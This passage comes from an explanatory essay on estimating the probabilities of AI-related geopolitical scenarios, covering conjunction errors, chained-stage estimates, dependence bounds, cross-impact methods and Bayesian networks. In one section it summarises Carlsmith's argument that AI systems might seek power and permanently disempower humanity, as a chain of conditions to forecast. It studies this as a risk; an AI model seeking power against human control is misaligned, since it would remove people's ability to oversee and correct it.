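Forecasters can also use the causal methods to find variables that the grid lacks, such as how large a first-mover advantage governments expect. They can add these to the grid or keep them within each row, as in the calculation above. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), keeps some of the causal detail within its five scenarios. It organises them by the speed of AI progress and by whether one actor or several control development, then gives each scenario two endings. To turn those ten endings into a forecast, someone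 would still have to judge how likely each ending is within its scenario.

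## Why a combination is less probable than its parts, and how people misjudge it

Causal detail makes a scenario easier to believe, but it also makes the scenario less probable, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true. The arithmetic is clearest when a forecaster builds up a combination one condition at a time. For three conditions *A*, *B* and *C*:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

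None of these factors can exceed 1, so each new condition either lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged. In the invented example, if the three conditions are independent, adding a regional crisis to severe US-China rivalry reduces the probability from 50% to 10%, and adding fractured alliances reduces it to 3%. The probability stays the same only if the earlier conditions guarantee the new one. For example, adding regional tension to a scenario that already includes a Chinese blockade of Taiwan does not make it less probable.

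The rule also applies to outcomes. In the first version of the example, the chance of an open race is 90% if all three stresses are present, but the chance that all three are present *and* a race begins is 2.7%.

People tend to overestimate the probability of a combination like this when they judge it as a whole story, but they can easily underestimate it when they split it into many steps and multiply their probabilities.

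### Professional forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

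The forecasters rated the combination more than three times as probable as the break alone. Two other pairs of questions showed the same pattern, one of them in a separate study of 245 students. The figures are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | A break in US-Soviet relations: 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
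| Forecasters | A 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall: 0.36% |
| Students | A North American flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think the cause misleads people because they more naturally ask how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are. The answer to the first question is higher, and it raises their estimate for the second. A forecaster who has just written down a 90% chance of a race given all three stresses could make the same error when judging the 2.7%.

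No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version of the question. Perhaps the first group did not think of Poland, in which case its 0.14% was too low and the second group benefited from the reminder. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but we cannot tell which from the averages alone.

A forecaster who learns something from a scenario therefore has to revise the probability of the outcome as well as that of the story. Anyone who reads about Poland and gives the invasion and the break together a 0.47% chance must give a break by any route at least that chance. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of setting probabilities.

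### Did people misread the question?

Their best-known experiment concerns Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argue that people who answer this way may be reading the question sensibly, since "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. People may also take "bank teller", listed next to "feminist bank teller", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins writes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that Gigerenzer also claims many such biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies.

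Tversky and Kahneman had tested several of these readings. When they asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, without using the word "probable", 56% still chose the combination. In another experiment, students bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was a shorter one with a green added at the front, so it could never appear without the shorter one. With real money at stake, 65% bet on the longer sequence. Doctors made the same error about patients' symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who were asked confirmed they had understood the question as intended.

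The criticism is even weaker for the Istanbul experiment. The first group could not have taken "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion", because its question did not mention an invasion. Both groups gave percentages, which are hard to mistake for a measure of plausibility. Some in the second group may have estimated the chance of a break *if* the Soviet Union invaded, but 0.47% would be a strangely low answer to that question.

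However, Gigerenzer is right that wording matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Many students gave the second group the higher figure. Far fewer did so when they were asked for a number of men instead of a percentage, or when they first estimated how many were over 55.

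| How the students answered | Share who put the combination higher |
|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after first estimating the share over 55 | 31% |
| In numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| In numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating the number over 55 | 11% |

A forecaster can use both techniques by imagining 1,000 versions of 2030. In the invented example, 500 of them include severe rivalry, 200 include a regional crisis, 300 include fractured alliances, and 30 include all three. A forecaster can't survey futures the way a doctor can survey men, so the technique may help less with one-off events. But it still puts the combination next to its parts, which makes it easy to see if the combination has been rated more likely than one of them.

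Seeing a combination and its parts side by side matters even for experts. When Tversky and Kahneman showed both Linda statements to 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% rated the combination as more probable. When different people judged the combination and its parts, training in statistics made no difference. Planners who read one scenario at a time also lack the side-by-side comparison.

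### How added detail pushes the total above 100%

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, $s$, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

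$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Splitting a description into specific cases, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to bring more evidence to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an open race" has a support of 3 and "no race" has 7. The judged probability of a race is then 3/10, or 30%. The forecaster now splits the race into three cases, in which it follows a Taiwan crisis, failed talks or a technical breakthrough, with supports of 2, 2 and 1. These add up to 5, so the judged probability of a race rises to 5/12, or 42%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. Splitting "no race" into cases would lower the figure instead.

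Scenario sets are designed to unpack the future into specific possibilities, and they often give more detail to one side, favourable or unfavourable, than to the other. The first set from the Government Office for Science, for instance, left out futures that were largely favourable. If support theory is right, reading five detailed accounts of difficult futures would tend to raise a reader's estimate of how likely trouble is.

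Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* tested the effect on political experts. As Econlib (2006) recounts, the experts worked through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. As the experts imagined increasingly specific events, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then exploring closer ties with the United States, each one came to seem more likely.

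The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. That result is less conclusive than the 158% total, which would be wrong whatever happened. If Canada had broken up, an exercise that makes people take unlikely events seriously would have looked much better.

Open-minded specialists, the "foxes" who in Tetlock's terms draw on many ideas, were the most affected. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the odder possibilities and so avoided the error. But foxes were better forecasters overall in Tetlock's research. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Such experts may also be slow to notice when events depart from their theory.

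The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. If an expert's figures add up to 158%, a scenario at 40% falls to about 25%. This assumes that the expert overestimated every scenario by the same proportion, which is doubtful if one scenario's description runs to three pages and another's to three lines.

A full grid of scenarios only partly protects against these misjudgments. The probabilities of the eight joint scenarios must add up to 100%, but that check doesn't apply to the chances of a race within each scenario. If vivid stories lead a forecaster to add ten percentage points to the chance of a race in every row, the forecast rises from 33.5% to 43.5%, and the scenario probabilities still add up to 100%. This inflation is easier to catch if the forecaster also writes down the chance of "no race" in each row, with reasons for it.

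### Multiplying ten conditions

Forecasters make the opposite error when they list everything that must happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, did this for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The forecast is old, but its structure is still instructive. The last column shows the probability that all the conditions so far hold.

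| Condition | Probability given the earlier conditions | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
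| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

For the war condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mainly consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They expect the resulting sanctions to shut down most of the world's AI chip production, even without a wider war. They also think AGI would make war more likely, because a country such as Russia could see that it was about to lose its exports and military power. Yet removing the war condition would raise their estimate only modestly, from 0.4% to about 0.6%.

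In the invented example, a regional crisis has the opposite effect and makes an open race *more* likely. Both effects are possible, since a blockade of Taiwan could cut off the chips and also make governments more determined to get ahead. But a forecaster who copied "no war" from this list into a forecast of an arms race would treat one of the main causes of a race as an obstacle to it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if each condition had a 79% chance, the combined probability would be only about 10%. A combined probability of 50% would require about 93% for every condition, and few people would feel comfortable giving ten such confident answers.

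*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, using six conditions that must all hold: (1) powerful AI that makes its own plans becomes possible and affordable; (2) there are strong incentives to build it; (3) versions that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of these systems seek power and do great damage; (5) the problem grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

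Carlsmith's estimate was about 5% in April 2021 and more than 10% by May 2022. An estimate that multiplies six probabilities can double after small changes to each one. For example, six steps of 61% each give about 5%, and six steps of 68% each give about 10%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and warned about putting subjective probabilities on loosely defined claims in a long argument.

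### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

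A single surprise would not prove much, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and so more likely to survive the remaining ones, but Silver's figures did not account for this.

Yudkowsky identifies three faults in arguments of this kind:

- Forecasters use the probability of each stage on its own, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. Even those who know this find it hard to adjust far enough for a surprise they are only imagining.
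- They overlook other routes to the same result, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the first two faults into account. They raised some probabilities and lowered others to fit a world on its way to transformative AGI. For example, they assumed that such a world would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also tried to keep their steps general enough to cover different technical routes. But their definition of transformative AGI requires some steps that would not matter for other questions. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, which takes robots, but governments could race to build AI for cyberattacks or weapons design without robots. The 0.4% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the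 chance of an AI arms race.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, challenged Carlsmith's figure in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had also set out the argument in three steps, again with a result of about 5%. Soares gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways the three steps don't cover. Carlsmith suggested some of these in reply, such as people building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

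The exchange is also evidence for multiplying. Using the same three steps, one person arrived at 5% and another at 77%, so the format does not force a low answer. As Soares acknowledged, a gap that large reflects a real disagreement about AI, and splitting the question into steps helps locate it.

Others have defended the method more directly. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that the other routes people had suggested seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". This is only one person's memory, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's advice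 never to reason this way.

A harder criticism to answer is that forecasters go wrong even when they try to use conditional probabilities. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that the method gives systematically low answers. But Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally judge a combination to be *more* probable than the product of their own estimates for its parts. They think breaking a question down and calculating offers some protection against this. A forecaster can use both findings by estimating a combination as a whole and again in steps. If the estimate for the whole is much higher, either the story makes the combination seem too likely or the estimates for the steps are too low, and it is worth finding out which.

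### Checking a chain of conditions

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster is estimating the chance that the United States and China will have a binding AI agreement by the end of 2030. The forecaster lists five steps and, unsure about each, gives each one a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives about 3%. The last column shows what happens when the forecaster assumes at each step that the earlier ones have succeeded.

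| Step | First guess | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments open formal talks by the end of 2028 | 50% | 50% |
| They agree on limits | 50% | 50% |
| They agree on inspections | 50% | 60% |
| Both sign | 50% | 90% |
| Both ratify | 50% | 80% |
| All five | 3.1% | 10.8% |

A 90% chance that Washington and Beijing will sign an AI treaty is reasonable if they have already agreed on limits and inspections, because by then they have settled the hardest questions. Without that agreement, the same estimate sounds absurd.

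The forecaster next looks for other routes to a treaty. An AI accident in 2029 might frighten both governments into an emergency treaty even if they had held no formal talks by the end of 2028. The forecaster gives this route a 4% probability. Adding each new route as it comes to mind, without lowering the probability of another ending, would repeat the mistake of Tetlock's experts. Writing out every ending ensures that the 4% is subtracted from one of the others.

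| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| No talks by the end of 2028, and no treaty | 46% |
| No talks by the end of 2028, but an emergency treaty after an accident | 4% |
| Talks, but no agreed limits | 25% |
| Agreed limits, but no inspections | 10% |
| Agreed limits and inspections, but no signed treaty | 1.5% |
| A signed treaty that one side fails to ratify | 2.7% |
| A ratified treaty after formal talks | 10.8% |
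| Total | 100% |

Two of the endings produce a binding agreement, and their combined chance is 14.8%, nearly five times the first answer. The table also shows that the forecast is most open to challenge on whether talks begin by the end of 2028. Half of the probability depends on this, so new evidence about it matters far more than a better estimate of the chance of ratification.

The forecaster can also merge some steps to check whether the number of steps affects the answer. It made little difference in Carlsmith's argument, which gave about 5% with either six steps or three. The forecaster's figures here imply a 30% chance (50% × 60%) of agreeing on both limits and inspections once talks have begun. If the forecaster would have said 50% when asked about the two together, at least one of those figures needs to change.

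## How dependence between variables changes the numbers

Rivalry, crises and alliances can affect one another, just as each step towards a treaty affects the next. Their separate probabilities therefore do not determine how likely they are to occur together. In the invented example, severe US-China rivalry has a probability of 50%, a regional crisis 20% and fractured US alliances 30%. From those figures alone, the probability of all three stresses together could be anything from 0 to 20%. It would be 0 if every crisis left the alliances intact, 3% if the three stresses were independent, and 20% if crises happened only under severe rivalry and always fractured the alliances.

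These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who in 1935 proved that no tighter limits are possible without information about dependence. For *n* events with probabilities $a_1$ to $a_n$:

$$\max(0,\; a_1 + \dots + a_n - (n-1)) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n) \;\le\; \min(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

Under the conjunction rule, the probability that several conditions all hold can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. The lower limit is above zero only when the conditions are likely. For example, three conditions with a probability of 80% each must coincide at least 40% of the time.

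*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) calls the belief that analysts can ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis. It recommends using bounds when analysts do not know how two events are related, and shows that knowing just the direction of the relationship narrows them. If severe rivalry can only make a crisis more likely, the probability that both occur is between 10% and 20%, rather than between 0 and 20%.

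A correlation coefficient can mislead a forecaster because, for yes-or-no events, it usually cannot reach 1 or −1. Ferson and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%, whose correlation must lie between −0.34 and 0.83. For rivalry and a crisis, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5. A forecaster who guessed 0.7 would be implying that the two occur together 24% of the time, which is impossible because crises occur less often than that.

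### Crises that split allies and crises that bind them

A forecaster can improve on bounds by adding one variable at a time. Suppose a crisis has a 35% chance under severe rivalry and a 5% chance under milder rivalry. Each kind of rivalry is 50% likely, so the overall chance of a crisis is still 20%. The chance that alliances fracture then depends on both rivalry and the crisis. In the "splitting chain", allies fall out over how to respond to a crisis, while in the "binding chain", a crisis under severe rivalry frightens them into standing together. All the figures are invented.

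| Rivalry and crisis | Probability | Alliances fracture (splitting chain) | Alliances fracture (binding chain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rivalry and a crisis | 17.5% | 50% | 10% |
| Severe rivalry, no crisis | 32.5% | 34% | 35% |
| Milder rivalry and a crisis | 2.5% | 28% | 29% |
| Milder rivalry, no crisis | 47.5% | 20% | 34% |
| All cases | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The bottom row is the average of the rows above it, weighted by their probabilities, and it shows that fractured alliances keep their 30% in both chains. A forecaster looking only at the marginal probabilities could not tell the two chains apart. But the probability of all three stresses occurring together is 17.5% × 50% = 8.75% in the splitting chain, nearly three times the 3% that independence gives. In the binding chain it is 17.5% × 10% = 1.75%, little more than half the independent figure.

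In the binding chain, severe rivalry makes a crisis seven times as likely as milder rivalry does, yet the worst case is still less likely than under independence. Dependence between the variables is therefore no reason by itself to raise the probability of the worst case. Only evidence about how allies behave in crises can show which chain is more accurate.

### Why the overall forecast barely moves

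In the simpler version of the example, the chance of an open race depends only on the number of stresses, and the forecast under independence was 23.4%. The table shows the recomputed forecast for both chains.

| Stresses present | Chance of an open race | Probability if independent | Splitting chain | Binding chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 28% | 38% | 31.35% |
| One | 20% | 47% | 32.75% | 39.05% |
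| Two | 40% | 22% | 20.5% | 27.85% |
| Three | 80% | 3% | 8.75% | 1.75% |
| Forecast of an open race | | 23.4% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Share of the forecast from the worst scenario | | 10% | 27% | 6% |

The splitting chain nearly triples the probability of the worst scenario but adds only about two points to the forecast. The average number of stresses is one in every column, so stresses that cluster in some futures must be missing from others. The probability of the calm scenario, which has no stresses, rises from 28% to 38% in the splitting chain.

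Dependence changes the forecast in the table only because each additional stress raises the chance of a race by more than the one before (10 points, then 20, then 40). If each stress instead added 15 points to the 10% chance in the calm scenario, the forecast would be 25% in every column. With the table's increments, the forecast must lie between 20% and 29%, whatever the pattern of dependence. It would be 20% if exactly one stress were always present, and 29% if the stresses overlapped as much as possible, with every crisis accompanied by fractured alliances, and alliances fracturing only under severe rivalry.

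A two-point change can still matter to the ministry that begins costly preparations once the chance of a race passes 25%, because it would wait if it assumed independence but act if it assumed the splitting chain. The worst scenario's share of the risk also affects what the ministry prepares for. Futures in which it would face a hostile China, a crisis and unreliable allies at the same time account for a tenth of the risk of a race under independence, but more than a quarter in the splitting chain.

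Dependence has a much larger effect on outcomes that require several stresses at once. Suppose an attack on AI facilities has a 40% chance if all three stresses are present and cannot happen otherwise. Its probability is 1.2% under independence, 3.5% in the splitting chain and 0.7% in the binding chain, a fivefold difference between the two chains. Dependence also affects outcomes that require all the stresses to be absent. A treaty that can succeed only under those conditions would have a chance in 28% of futures under independence and in 38% in the splitting chain.

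The more conditions an outcome requires, the further off an estimate that assumes independence can be. If two stresses each have a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of both is 4% if they are independent, but can be as high as 20% if they are dependent, which is five times as much. With five such stresses, the figures are 0.032% and 20%, and the higher is 625 times the lower. Engineers learned this from backup systems, where one fire or flood can disable every component at once. Ferson and colleagues cite a standard handbook's finding that such shared causes can often dominate random hardware failures. A common driver could likewise produce several stresses at once.

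### Cross-impact analysis

A forecaster can write down all seven probabilities in a chain of three variables, but ten or twenty variables require too many to write down. Forecasters have therefore developed several ways to ask experts about dependence without asking about every combination.

The oldest began as a promotional gift. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that he and Olaf Helmer designed a game called *Future* for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company in 1966. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. A typical study now has five steps:

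1. Analysts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability of each event.
3. For every pair, the experts estimate the new probability of one event if the other happens.
4. Analysts convert the probabilities to odds and work out how much each event multiplies the odds of every other. If severe rivalry raises the chance of a crisis from 20% to 35%, for example, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.54, so the multiplier is about 2.2.
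5. A computer picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others, and continues until it has settled every event. It repeats this many times and counts how often each event happens.

The third step includes a useful check, because the answers have to respect the Fréchet bounds. For two events *A* and *B*:

$$\frac{P(A) + P(B) - 1}{P(B)} \;\le\; P(A \mid B) \;\le\; \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

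In the running example, the chance of a crisis under severe rivalry cannot exceed the 20% overall chance of a crisis divided by the 50% chance of severe rivalry, or 40%. An expert who answers 60% has to lower that answer, raise the 20% or lower the 50%. Gordon considers learning from such corrections one of the main benefits of the method. The check works only if the 20% estimate allows for the possibility of severe rivalry. In some studies, experts estimate each event as if none of the others had happened. A forecaster who mixes the two kinds of estimate will count the effect of rivalry twice or miss it.

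Gordon acknowledges several drawbacks of the method. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events require 1,560, and he warns that people estimating that many are likely to tire before they finish. Nobody has proved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. The method also covers only pairs of events, although the important interactions may involve three or more.

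The splitting chain shows how relying on pairs can go wrong. Severe rivalry on its own raises the chance of fractured alliances from 30% to about 40%, and a crisis on its own raises it to about 47%. A program that multiplied the odds for both would put the chance at 58% when rivalry and a crisis occur together, but the correct figure is 50%. Most crises in the chain happen under severe rivalry, so part of the apparent effect of a crisis comes from rivalry, and the program would count that part twice.

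In an early critique, *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the requirements that a set of probability estimates must meet and proposed replacing the random simulation with bounds on how often events occur together.

### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, use scores instead of probabilities. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to find possible stable futures in systems with many interdependent variables. Analysts list the variables and their possible states, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every state of the other variables, usually from −3 to 3. To test a scenario, they add up the scores that each possible state of a variable receives from the states of the other variables in that scenario. The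 scenario is consistent if every variable is already in its highest-scoring state, because then no variable is pushed to change.

In the splitting chain, each stressed state might give one point to each of the other two stressed states, and each calmer state one point to each of the other two calmer states. A scenario with severe rivalry, a crisis and intact alliances is then inconsistent, because the rivalry and the crisis each give a point to fractured alliances. Every other mixture is inconsistent for the same reason, which leaves only the calm scenario and the worst one.

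Those two scenarios have a combined probability of 46.75% in the splitting chain, so the method would discard futures that together hold more than half of the probability. Mixed futures are common even when each stress makes the others more likely, because that effect may be weak or slow. An "inconsistent" scenario is therefore not necessarily improbable.

The dependences between variables can leave no consistent scenario, even when they describe a possible world. Suppose that severe rivalry promotes a crisis, a crisis keeps alliances intact, intact alliances make rivalry milder, and the opposite states have the opposite effects. Severe rivalry then leads to milder rivalry, which leads back to severe rivalry, so tension rises and falls and none of the eight scenarios is consistent.

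Salo, Tosoni and colleagues make both criticisms in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* (2021). In an example from Weimer-Jehle's original paper, only three of 324 scenarios were consistent, and Salo and colleagues construct cases where none are. They consider this dangerous in safety work, where the scenarios that analysts leave out still carry risk.

The method makes more sense for choosing scenarios than for forecasting. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, run by ZIRIUS, the German research institute that developed the method, recommends such methods for problems that are too complex to work through mentally and on which only qualitative knowledge exists. A planner who needs three or four consistent scenarios may well want the self-sustaining ones, and the method finds them more systematically than a panel judging what seems odd.

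### Turning experts' judgements into probabilities

Salo and colleagues return to probabilities, with a simpler question for the experts: how many times more likely does one state become if another is known to hold? The answer is a multiplier:

$$C = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

In both chains, the multiplier for severe rivalry and a crisis is 35%/20%, or 1.75. The same multiplier applies in reverse, so a crisis makes severe rivalry 1.75 times as likely, raising it from 50% to 87.5%. Using one multiplier for both directions halves the number of questions. The multiplier does not depend on which event causes the other, or on whether either does. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm, which tend to go off together although neither triggers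 the other.

Experts may give ranges instead of single figures. A computer then finds the highest and lowest risk that can result from any joint probabilities consistent with the experts' answers. If the highest risk is tolerable, the analysts can stop. If the lowest is too high, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the analysts ask the experts for more information.

Salo and colleagues tried this on a model of a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, with nine uncertain factors and 1,152 scenarios. They asked how likely radiation was to exceed a safety limit. The figures are illustrative, not an assessment of the real site.

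| Information used | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Marginal probabilities only | 57.6% |
| With multipliers for the factors that influence each other | 57.1% |
| With the statement that six of the nine factors are almost independent of one another | 42.7% |

The last step made by far the biggest difference. In it, the analysts stated that the six factors that drive the other three in the model, among them earthquakes and the flow of water, were nearly independent of one another. Until then, the calculation could treat all six as going wrong together. Experts who are asked about dependence naturally concentrate on the strong links, but a forecaster also needs to know which links are weak.

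The same search on the running example, using only the marginal probabilities, gives the 20% to 29% range for an open race. Adding the multipliers for the three pairs in the splitting chain narrows the forecast to between 25.4% and 25.6%, and the probability of all three stresses to between about 7% and 9.5%. The pairwise multipliers therefore nearly determine the overall forecast, but they leave more uncertainty about the worst scenario, in which all three stresses occur. Even if all three pairs were independent, the probability of that scenario could be anywhere from 0 to 6%.

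The method fails if the experts contradict themselves, which they usually do when they fill in a large table. Roponen and Salo therefore look for the joint probabilities closest to the experts' answers. Their program adds one variable at a time, keeps the marginal probabilities exactly as given, and adjusts the rest to fit the multipliers as closely as possible.

They used it to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. Eleven variables with three states each gave 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop calculated all the probabilities in 3.9 seconds. The experts answered on a scale from −3 to 3, which the analysts converted to multipliers from one-third to three. Some answers were impossible. For instance, the experts said that steady growth in the industry would make some levels of printing cost more likely and none less likely, which can't be true because one of the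 levels had to occur.

A forecaster could easily make a similar mistake with rivalry and crises. A top score of 3 would mean a 60% chance of a crisis under severe rivalry and a 30% chance of both together, which is impossible because the chance of a crisis is only 20%. The largest possible multiplier for this pair is 2. A program that replaces an impossible answer with the nearest possible one without telling the expert saves time, but it can hide a misunderstanding that the expert would have corrected. Roponen and Salo partly solve this by identifying the answers that differ most from the final probabilities, so that the experts can revise them. A harder problem is that many sets of joint probabilities may fit the same answers equally well. The set the program returns depends on where its search begins, and for a rare combination this can affect the estimated probability as much as the experts'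 judgement does.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables depend on each other. Each variable is a circle, with arrows coming in from the variables that directly affect it and a table of its probabilities for every combination of those variables' states. The two chains are small networks, with an arrow from rivalry to crisis and arrows from both to alliances. To build a larger network, a forecaster puts the variables in order, decides which earlier variables directly affect each new one, and fills in the tables. The probability of any joint scenario is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

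A network of three variables with an arrow between every pair needs the same seven probabilities as the full grid. Leaving out arrows reduces this number. A full grid of ten two-state variables requires 1,023 probabilities, but a network needs at most 35 if no variable has more than two arrows pointing to it.

Networks are especially useful for updating a forecast. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan begins. If the stresses are independent, the chance of an open race rises from 23.4% to 39%, because one stress is now certain. In the splitting chain it rises to 56%, because the crisis is also evidence of severe rivalry and makes fractured alliances more likely. In the binding chain it rises to only 42%. The three forecasts were within about two points of each other before the crisis and are up to 17 points apart after it. A forecaster who ignores dependence may therefore look well calibrated in quiet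 years but react far too little when a crisis begins.

However, leaving out an arrow is a strong claim. If there is no arrow from rivalry to alliances, then once a forecaster knows whether there is a crisis, rivalry provides no further information about alliances. Forecasters may omit an arrow only because they did not think of the connection. The arrows also cannot form a loop, even though rivalry can cause a crisis that makes rivalry worse. The usual solution is to give each variable a date, so that rivalry in 2027 affects a crisis in 2028, which affects rivalry in 2029. This is closer to how events unfold, but it multiplies the number of tables.

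### Measuring how far a scenario is from normal

Banks face a similar problem when they test whether they could survive a bad year. They want scenarios that are severe but plausible, and a fall in share prices may be plausible alongside one change in interest rates but not another. Flood and Korenko (2015), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, draw their scenarios from a joint probability distribution so that the shocks fit together. Other analysts measure a scenario's plausibility by its Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from average conditions after allowing for how much each variable normally varies and how the variables move together. For two shocks of $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations with correlation $\rho$, the distance is:

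$$d = \sqrt{\frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

A forecaster might measure rivalry by the fall in US-China trade and regional tension by the number of Chinese military flights near Taiwan. If both are two standard deviations worse than usual, the scenario's distance from the average is 2.83 if the variables are uncorrelated but only 2.24 if their correlation is 0.6. If both follow a bell curve, about 1.8% of outcomes would be further from the average than this scenario with no correlation, and about 8.2% would be with a correlation of 0.6. With a correlation of −0.6, the distance would be 4.47, and the scenario would be close to impossible.

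The procedure is to estimate the averages and correlations from past data, set a maximum distance, and search within it for the scenario that does the most damage. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) use this kind of search in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* to find the worst loss for a bank. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) also gives a way to measure how extreme a manager's own scenario is and, if it is too extreme, gives a more plausible version.

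Breuer and colleagues also show how to set the variables that a scenario does not mention. The most plausible choice is their expected value given the stressed variables, rather than their average, which many people would use. If trade is two standard deviations worse than usual and the correlation between worse trade and more military flights is 0.6, the expected number of flights is 1.2 standard deviations above average, which gives a distance of 2. Leaving flights at their average gives a distance of 2.5, so a scenario of severe rivalry with everything else normal is less plausible, even though it may look cautious.

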